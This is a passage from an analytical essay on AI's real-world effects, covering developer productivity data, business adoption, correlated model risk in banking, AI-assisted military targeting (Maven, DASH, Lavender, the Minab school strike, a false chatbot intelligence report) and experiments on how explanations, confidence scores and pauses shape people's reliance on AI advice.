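Software companies seem to have this problem. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* cites data from CircleCI, which sells an automated code-testing service. The number of tests and related jobs completed on the service rose by 59%, but the median team added 7% fewer changes to the main version of its software. A few very active teams may account for much of the rise. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from another vendor, Faros AI. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had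 grown several times faster than their output. These figures have no control group, so other changes at the companies could explain part of the pattern.

A practitioner interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described the same effect, saying of AI-generated code that "individual speed can slow down the entire project team". Another could see that staff were producing more code but could not tell what it was worth. Cost comparisons can mislead for a similar reason. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) criticises the claim that AI does professional tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people. That figure includes only the cost of running the model, and leaves out the work of specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into everything else.

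Firms may also fail to notice that a tool isn't helping. After the first METR experiment, the developers estimated that AI had reduced their time by 20%. In other words, they thought AI cut a two-hour task to 96 minutes, when it actually lengthened it to about 143. A company that relied on their opinions would have bought more of a tool that was slowing them down. But people don't always overestimate AI's benefits. At Procter & Gamble, participants with AI wrote better proposals but were less likely to expect them to rank in the top 10%.

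A worker can also save time on something that matters little. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who estimated that AI made them three times as fast (the median answer) but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. Building it without AI would have taken far longer, but she might not have built it at all, because it isn't important to her project. Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains.

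### Adoption, profits and national productivity

In a Gallup survey covering the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it daily. By late 2026, a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to the Census Bureau.

Effects on profit were less common. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. AlgeriaTech's *The Measurement Problem That Enterprises Are Finally Confronting* cites a PwC survey of 4,454 executives in which only 12% said AI had both raised revenue and cut costs, and 56% said they were getting no benefit from it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in US nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a rate near the bottom of its range over the previous two years.

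These figures are consistent with the experiments. Suppose the 16% of employees who use AI daily save a tenth of their working time, and nobody else saves any. If everyone's work is equally valuable, the saving across the workforce is 1.6%. Spread over three years, that would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, even if employees used all the saved time productively. A change in business investment or in the mix of jobs could easily hide an effect of this size.

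Faster growth wouldn't prove that the experiments apply to the whole economy either, because productivity can also rise when companies buy better machines or close their least efficient plants. Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't is also unreliable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the two groups differ in many other ways. A well-managed company may both adopt AI early and grow faster for reasons unrelated to AI.

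Profit is also a poor measure of the benefit to the economy. A bank that cuts the cost of processing loans should see its profits rise, but if all banks do so, competition may force them to pass the savings on to borrowers, who benefit while the banks' profits stay the same. Executives who answer surveys also can't observe what their profits would have been without AI.

Of the experiments above, only the Kenyan one randomly assigned AI to businesses and measured their profits. It found no detectable average effect, which is a reason not to assume that gains on tasks will raise profits. But it covered very small firms for two months and used a model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about a large bank using the systems of late 2026.

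A common explanation for weak results is that companies need time to reorganise around a new technology. The lending example supports this, since the bank gains little until it hires lawyers or changes how it prepares contracts. But this explanation could excuse disappointing results indefinitely. Researchers could test it by introducing AI in randomly chosen branches of a bank, reorganising the work in half of those, and comparing completed loans and losses over several years.

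### When many firms make the same mistake

An AI system can improve each firm's decisions and still make the financial system more fragile. Suppose each of ten banks has a 5% chance a year of seriously misjudging the risk of its loans. An average of 0.5 banks a year will make this mistake whether the banks use different models or the same one, but banks that share a model are more likely to make it in the same year.

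| In a given year | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one bank makes the mistake | 40% | 5% |
| At least three banks make it | 1.2% | 5% |
| All ten banks make it | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

When banks use independent models, mistakes are frequent but usually affect one bank at a time, and the other banks can keep lending. A shared model that is twice as accurate cuts each bank's chance of a mistake to 2.5% a year, but all ten banks will then make the same mistake at once about every 40 years. A bank that tests only its own model will see the higher accuracy but not the risk to the banks as a group.

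Borrowers face a similar problem. If three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants and their errors are independent, all three will refuse only one good applicant in 1,000. If the banks use the same model in the same way, they will all refuse the same one in ten. Loan officers could correct some of these errors, but people who see the same wrong advice tend to make similar mistakes, as the simulated groups in the drone experiment did.

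Central banks and regulators have warned about this risk. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities in major economies, said that widespread use of the same models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing more alike and so worsen a crisis. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in 2025 that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the top three outside model providers accounted for 44% of all those that financial firms named.

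There is little evidence that this happens in practice. The warnings explain how a shared error could spread but don't measure how often one has. Banks that rely on the same few models also won't necessarily make the same decisions, because they can give a model different data and instructions, and many use it only to write emails or summarise documents. In 2025, the Financial Stability Board reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked comparable data.

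The Procter & Gamble experiment offers indirect evidence on whether people with AI make the same errors. Proposals written with AI were more similar in meaning to one another than those written without it, although their quality varied just as much. Proposals that GPT-4o wrote alone were even more similar, which suggests that the participants added some variety. But similar ideas for a razor or a toothbrush are not necessarily bad, and the experiment did not measure shared errors.

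Banks made the same mistakes as one another before they used AI. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many underestimated the risk of American mortgages, partly because they relied on the same credit ratings. So the relevant comparison is with banks that already copy one another and buy the same data, not with ten independent banks. One advantage of a shared model is that its supplier can correct a known flaw for every customer at once. To find out whether AI makes the problem worse, regulators could give many banks the same loan applications and count how often banks that use the same model wrongly approve or refuse the same applicants.

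## Speed, scale and error in AI-assisted intelligence and targeting

In the lending example, a faster credit report saved little time because the loan still had to wait for a lawyer. An army has the same bottleneck when software proposes targets faster than its staff can check them. The army can let the targets wait, assign more staff, or spend less time on each check.

### From sensor data to a commander's decision

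A military decision-support system collects data from many sensors and intelligence reports, picks out what may matter and presents it to the people who decide. The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that Google was the project's first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) describes as a long-term commitment.

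Suppose a drone films a truck that may be a missile launcher. Computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, detects and labels the truck. Maven shows the detection alongside data from satellites, radar and intelligence reports, so an analyst can see whether other evidence points to the same place. Maven can then propose the truck as a target, with coordinates and a priority. Legal advisers review the proposal, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves or rejects it. After a strike, AI tools help assess the result. This outline follows *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report that appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

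The version of Maven that US forces used against Iran in 2026 also included Claude, Anthropic's language model. Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Post's sources said the combination of Maven and Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

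Detecting an object is only part of identifying a target. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, the Maven software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. One survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, Maven detected a real vehicle, and the mistake was treating the people in it as enemies.

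Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. These figures predate the version used in Iran. They also combine all errors, so they don't separate false identifications, such as mistaking a civilian truck for a launcher, from missed launchers.

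### Twenty people against 2,000

The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco's study of the corps for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had some 2,000 people and was considered the most efficient in recent American history.

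The comparison concerns how efficiently a staff can process targets for artillery and other weapons, not how often the targets were correct or how many civilians a strike would have harmed. It also compares a unit's performance in exercises with a real war fought two decades earlier, so some of the saving may come from better networks and ordinary software rather than AI. And it leaves out the people elsewhere who keep the underlying intelligence up to date, though a team of 20 can receive an outdated record as easily as a team of 2,000.

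The corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people split that work equally, with one person making each decision, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force tested battle management software in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Battle management includes choosing a course of action, which is a plan for which aircraft to send, by which route and with what support.

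The Air Force reported that in the second sprint, software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working without it. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives results for the third sprint, held in Las Vegas in September 2025. Six industry teams and one Air Force team built tools and tested them with American, British and Canadian personnel in a simulated battle.

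| DASH 3 | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Less than 1 minute |
| Courses of action judged viable | 48% | 97% (best tools) |

The time saving is so large that measurement flaws are unlikely to explain it. The figures for quality are weaker evidence because they compare the best tools with typical human performance. If the other tools did much worse, the average tool's advantage would be smaller. Henley, who works in public affairs for the Air Force, does not report how many plans the judges scored, who the judges were or what they counted as viable.

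Although the experiment's name refers to teaming, it compared people with AI, so it also can't show whether people improved the AI's plans or made them worse. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that users still had work to do.

The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. The organisers said they saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant AI output), but we can't tell how rare such errors are without knowing how many plans they checked. Real operations would add damaged communications and an enemy who tries to mislead the software.

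### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel used two targeting systems in Gaza that drew worldwide attention. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and the army has acknowledged using it to produce targets quickly. Lavender, according to the Israeli magazine +972, rated people by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Most public information about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 reporter Yuval Abraham for an investigation published in April 2024.

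The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The army approved wide use of the system after it checked a random sample of several hundred and found that about 90% had links to Hamas. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites +972's description of the staff as a "rubber stamp". The officers also said that the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

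The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. This conflicts with the officers' account of what the system did. The army also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders assessed each strike for proportionality. The two accounts of human review may differ partly because the army described what its rules required, while the officers described what they had done.

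If the officers' figures are right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. The army did not attack everyone on the list. At 20 seconds each, one person could review the whole list in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Checking that a target was male could catch some errors, such as when a phone had passed to a woman, but not a male police officer or aid worker whom the system had mistaken for a militant.

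According to the officers, the army measured the error rate, accepted it and set a pace that left little time to find the errors. An analyst who approved targets in 20 seconds was doing roughly what the organisation expected. If their account is right, the model's errors are only part of the explanation, and the main failure lay in commanders' orders and the pace they set, even if individual analysts also trusted the system too much. This would also explain why the Israeli participants in *Black Box Warfare*, who had no such orders, were reluctant to approve strikes based on AI intelligence.

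### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media have given higher figures, such as 168 children and 14 adults.

The evidence of American responsibility is strong. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next to the school, and the United States was the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. The school building had once been part of the base, but satellite images show that a fence separated them by 2016. The school had its own entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink.

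President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. He later said old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to it, but doubted that a conclusive report was possible. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility. As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials. The New York Times reported the inquiry's preliminary findings in March. Later details came from the Los Angeles Times (summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*), CNN (Cohen's July article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*) and Bloomberg (summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Together,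 these reports describe several points at which someone could have prevented the strike.

| Possible safeguard | What reportedly happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst's note | In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site, using a tool with no link to the official target database | The Decoder |
| The target database | The record still described the school as a military site | The New York Times |
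| Warnings about old data | Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" | Cohen |
| Target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence | It is unclear whether anyone requested it | The Decoder |
| Review of Maven's recommendations | Some staff trusted them too much | EconoTimes |
| Civilian-harm specialists | They did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked their absence partly to staff cuts | EconoTimes |

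The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering information by hand. Its automated replacement is years late. Analysts reviewed the building several times without correcting the record.

#### Did AI cause the strike?

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they considered an ordinary human one. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, because the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. Bloomberg's sources later described a larger role for Maven. They said the system took in the outdated record and included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day. They also said it cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

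These accounts are compatible, because Maven could have recommended the school without being the source of the false information. If a database lists a building as a naval facility and Maven recommends it for that reason, an officer still has only one piece of evidence. The danger is that she will treat the recommendation as confirmation and make the same mistake as the radiologists who counted evidence from one X-ray twice.

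Deference to computers alone also doesn't explain the reported behaviour. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the Pentagon's software for developing targets had built-in warnings about old data. If so, the military trusted the software's target recommendations but overrode its recommendation to delay.

The school would probably not have been a target if its record had been correct. If commanders had heeded the warnings, analysts would probably have looked at newer images and seen a playground. Without Maven, planners might still have taken the same site from an old list. A similar error occurred in 1999, long before such systems existed, when the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and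 the bombing killed three people.

The strongest evidence therefore points to failures in data and command. Speed may also have contributed, since CNN's anonymous sources said commanders bypassed the warnings in a rush to provide targets. Maven may have made the error more likely by speeding up the process and giving staff false confidence. The full inquiry could change this assessment, particularly if it finds that planners would not have selected the school as a first-day target without Maven.

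The legal question does not depend on the answer. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that even if nobody meant to hit a school, the US military had to take all feasible precautions and clearly failed to. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

#### What the military changed

US Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reports that the system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more public information and tightened its rules for reviewing planned targets before a strike.

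These changes address the suspected cause, since a comparison with a public map might have exposed the error in Minab. But Maven still can't correct the official database. If Maven flags a school and nobody updates the record, the same error can reappear in the next target list. And more flags would help only if commanders stopped ignoring them.

The military may have learned less from the strike than it could have. After a notable strike, analysts normally examine all the relevant intelligence in the third stage of a battle damage assessment. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this stage for Minab by early July. One US official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace it, while another source said both could have gone ahead at once. Cohen's sources also said Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes.

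Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often result from assumptions that nobody challenges. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards, regardless of whether a person or a machine made the decision.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their four sources said the military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board it and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation.

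According to Schuler's (2026) summary of CNN's report, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used an AI chatbot again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

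CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) says it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, so there is no official account to compare with what the sources said. One source said the episode "almost started a war", but that is a judgment about how China would have reacted.

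The model produced a false conclusion. The analyst then failed to check it against the original documents, which anyone should do before circulating such a serious claim. The standard format also hid the weakness of the evidence. A commander who read "a chatbot inferred this from a cargo list" would probably have asked for confirmation, but the finished report looked like any other.

Nuclear smuggling is rare, which was another reason to check. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries such components, and a chatbot flags all of those ships but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. A flagged ship then has only about a 1% chance of carrying the components.

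Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where its data came from. Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but we do not know what the analyst checked or how reliable the chatbot had been.

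Unlike in Minab, people caught the error in time, which is evidence that human review can work, but they caught it dangerously late. According to Schuler, US military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying AI output. Whether a similar report is stopped may depend on who reads it.

### Does faster targeting erode restraint?

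All three cases involve errors or alleged errors. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that AI can increase destruction in war without any army breaking the law, a problem that would remain even if every target were correct.

They start from the premise that the law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them. Armies have usually struck fewer targets than the law allows, sometimes for moral or political reasons and sometimes because they could not find more. AI makes targets easier to find. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year, more than 180 times as many. If the army attacks most of them, it comes closer to striking every target the law allows.

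The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Commanders apply it to each attack separately, so the rule does not by itself prevent many strikes from together destroying a city, even if each strike is proportionate.

#### Is finding targets the real limit?

Producing targets faster leads to more strikes only if a shortage of targets was limiting the army. It may instead lack aircraft, missiles or people to approve the strikes. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system produced 100 in a day, of which the army attacked about half. By his figures, the army attacked about as many targets in a day as it had once produced in a year, which suggests that the supply of targets had been a limit in that case.

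The Iran war also suggests that an army can run out of targets before it runs out of weapons, and would then strike more targets if software found them. O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. In July the head of Central Command reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted". But many of the targets came from lists that predated the war, so AI's contribution to the total is unknown.

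Israel and the United States might also have caused similar destruction without AI. Allied bombers destroyed whole cities in the Second World War without it, and a determined government can choose to bomb larger areas. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this is a major open question and calls the restraint argument theoretical.

#### Could better targeting offset the larger number of strikes?

AI might also make each strike less harmful, for example by detecting civilians nearby. Total harm depends on both numbers:

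civilian deaths = number of strikes × average deaths per strike

Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes that kill an average of two civilians each, or 200 in total. If AI halves that average but the army uses it to carry out 500 strikes, civilian deaths rise to 500. The argument for restraint holds whenever the number of strikes grows by a larger factor than the harm per strike shrinks.

There is little public evidence that civilian harm per strike has fallen. Shabibi examined American strikes in Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's AI in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The US government keeps secret which strikes used AI, and it had loosened its rules for attacks in Somalia earlier that year. A before-and-after comparison therefore can't show whether AI increased or reduced civilian harm.

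More strikes could also save lives by ending a war sooner. The Iran war shows that a high rate of strikes doesn't guarantee a quick end, since the fighting was still going on nearly nine months later. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". However, one war can't settle whether more strikes tend to shorten wars.

#### Limits on lawful strikes

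Existing law should become more restrictive as an army works down a list of targets. The tenth-ranked headquarters offers more military advantage than the ten-thousandth storage shed, so the law should permit fewer civilian deaths in an attack on the shed. In practice, it gives commanders wide discretion in weighing military advantage against civilian deaths.

Shereshevsky and Shany suggest two alternative stricter rules for strikes that AI helps to plan. One would presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. The other would allow armies to harm civilians in these strikes only when the target is of high value. Shereshevsky recognises that lawyers would have to define a high-value target, and that an enemy could exploit the threshold by placing more of its forces among civilians.

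Deciding separately whether a lawful strike is wise can also preserve restraint. Under British doctrine, a legal adviser says whether the military could strike, and a policy adviser says whether it should. Summers (2026) notes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that a lawful strike can still divide a coalition or turn a local community against it. No fixed rule determines whether a strike is wise, so the policy adviser needs time to judge.

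### What an army does with the time it saves

The main reply to worries about tempo is that speed can free time for checking. If software prepares a target in minutes, analysts can use the hours they save to look for civilians or question the intelligence. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian officer in the DASH experiment, said similarly that AI could free up time for "the human aspects of warfare". Summers likewise argues that governments should improve oversight by using the technology that speeds up targeting.

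Whether this happens depends on how many targets commanders demand. Suppose 20 analysts each work ten hours a day, and without AI they spend 90 minutes preparing each target and 30 minutes checking it. They complete 100 a day. AI then cuts the preparation to six minutes. One proposed target in ten is wrong, and longer checks find more of the errors. (All the numbers are invented.)

| How the analysts work | Targets per day | Minutes per check | Share of errors found | Wrong targets approved per day |
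|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 30 | 50% | 5 |
| With AI, same number of targets | 100 | 114 | 80% | 2 |
| With AI, same time per check | 333 | 30 | 50% | 17 |
| With AI, ten times as many targets | 1,000 | 6 | 10% | 90 |

The same software can more than halve the number of mistakes or multiply it by 18. In the third row, each check is as careful as before, but wrong approvals more than triple because there are more targets. A commander who looks only at the share of correct strikes would see no change.

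The available evidence suggests that US forces used much of the time they saved in Iran to strike more targets. They hit more than 1,000 on the first day with Maven's help, and Cohen's sources said commanders bypassed warnings in a rush to provide targets. Feldstein describes the time available to review intelligence as "exceedingly small". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

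The changes to Maven after Minab show that the military can also use AI to check targets. Their effect is hard to judge from outside without knowing how many targets the new warnings flagged and how many of those the staff removed.

Extra time helps only if analysts use it to obtain new evidence. An officer could study the old database entry for Minab for two hours and still believe the school was a naval facility, while a recent satellite image might correct her in a minute. An analyst who sees only what Maven shows her cannot look for outside evidence, as people in the fact-checking experiment could by searching the web.

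The need for speed also varies by target. A mobile launcher may drive away within minutes, so a slow check can mean losing it and allowing an attack. Buildings don't move, so commanders can check them in advance, even if they want to hit many at once at the start of a war, before the enemy can react. The school in Minab had been separate from the base for about a decade, and its play area had been visible on Google Earth since 2017.

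## What improves or erodes people's use of AI advice

Even a commander with plenty of time can't check every target equally closely, so she needs some way to tell which recommendations are likely to be wrong. Designers and employers have proposed remedies including explanations, confidence scores, forced pauses and training. Many of these change how often people accept AI advice without helping them tell right advice from wrong.

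In the lending example, when the officer and the 90%-accurate model disagreed, the model was right 180 times and wrong 80 times. Suppose an explanation makes her ten percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong. She gains 18 correct decisions and loses 8, although she is no better at spotting errors. With the same explanation and a 70%-accurate model, she would gain 14 and lose 24.

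### Explanations

An explanation can help people check a recommendation, but it can also persuade them without helping them check it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Participants received advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the cars so that this advice was right 75% of the time.

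People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations raised people's accuracy by about three percentage points because they agreed with the AI more often, and it was right more often than they were.

Some participants also saw what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. When the two conclusions agreed, people who saw them followed correct advice more often than people who didn't (80% versus 71%) but caught fewer errors (25% versus 37.5%). They seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not the two conclusions agreed.

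Per 100 decisions across all the cars, this display produced 3.7 more correct ones where the AI was right and 1.5 fewer where it was wrong. The display does more harm than good if missing an AI error is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting good advice.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found that explaining an AI's predictions did not make people's decisions more accurate. Their experiment, from the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities, had 320 members of the public predict students' results or people's incomes. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but much of the increase came when the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations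 also slowed people's decisions.

Explanations are more useful when they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For example, a loan officer can quickly check a model's claim that an applicant's payslip shows a lower income than his application form. If the model's only explanation is that he resembles past defaulters, she has to assess the application herself.

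Checking an AI agent that carries out a long series of steps is harder still. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who reviewed a record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

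#### Why the meta-analysis is more favourable

In the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI teams outperformed people working alone by more when the AI explained its output (*p* = 0.002). This is compatible with the experiments above, because an explanation that merely persuades a person to follow a more accurate AI will increase her gain over working alone. The meta-analysis reports this link for augmentation but not for synergy.

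The meta-analysis also compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have had better AI systems or more suitable tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say it can't separate the effects of such overlapping features. Mishra and Marusich avoided this problem by randomly assigning explanations within one experiment. But some explanations contain useful facts, which may be why physicians in an experiment described earlier corrected more of a model's errors when they saw its reasoning.

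### Confidence scores

A confidence score helps people only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. Calibration doesn't ensure this. An AI that is right 66% of the time and always reports 66% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but people can't use its score to tell which answers to doubt.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) use the term metacognitive sensitivity for how well an AI's confidence scores distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. They measure it by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

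They also worked out how much an ideal user would gain. Suppose she is right with probability *H* in every case and follows the AI whenever its score implies a higher chance of being right than her own. Let *A* be the AI's accuracy and *d* the gap between its average confidence in right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. If the scores follow bell curves on that scale, then

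accuracy = *H*[*A*Φ(*k*) + (1 − *A*)Φ(*k* + *d*)] + *A*[1 − Φ(*k*)]

where *k* = (logit *H* − logit *A*)/*d* − *d*/2. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and logit *x* is ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]. The first term counts the cases where she keeps her own answer and is right, and the second counts those where she follows the AI and it is right.

To test the theory, Li and Steyvers showed 110 people short animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was most common. Participants answered alone, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. They learned the correct answer after each of 100 rounds. Alone, they were right 55% of the time, which is the value of *H* used for the third column.

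| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | Ideal user's accuracy | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

Better confidence scores raised people's accuracy by 11 points although the AI's own accuracy stayed the same. People advised by the 55%-accurate AI also did better than people advised by a 66%-accurate AI with less informative scores. A bank that chooses its model by accuracy alone could therefore pick the worse adviser. (Participants could slightly exceed the ideal figures because they were surer of some answers than others, which the simple formula ignores.)

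Each group had only 21 to 23 people, and the task required no expertise. Regular feedback also let participants learn how informative the scores were. The radiologists who saw CheXpert's probabilities had a harder problem because they had examined the same X-rays as the AI.

Good scores are also hard to provide. Developers can often improve a finished model's calibration by rescaling its scores, but improving the AUC usually requires changing the model or its training. Li and Steyvers found that AUC varied widely among language models.

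### Forced pauses and deciding first

A pause before the advice gives people a chance to form their own view. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three kinds of pause with 199 people, who had to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in pictured meals. Some had to click a button to see the advice, some had to answer first, and some had to wait 30 seconds. The simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

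When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if its advice appeared at once and 48% of the time if it appeared after a pause. However, pauses did not improve performance overall, as people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with a pause and 56% without one. These figures imply that pauses reduced accuracy from about 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right. People also found the system more complex with pauses.

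Even with a pause, people were right on only 27% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. Pauses also don't help in every task. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three methods of this kind failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

#### Keeping the judgments separate

*Beyond AI advice* evaluates the stricter approach described earlier, in which a person never sees the AI's answer and a second person decides when the first person and the AI disagree. The paper re-analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including diagnoses by dermatologists. It simulated the second person by combining answers that people had given without AI. This approach was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

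People who saw the advice tended to keep their first answer. When the AI correctly disagreed with them, they switched only 34% of the time, while the second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person backed the correct answer only 47% of the time.

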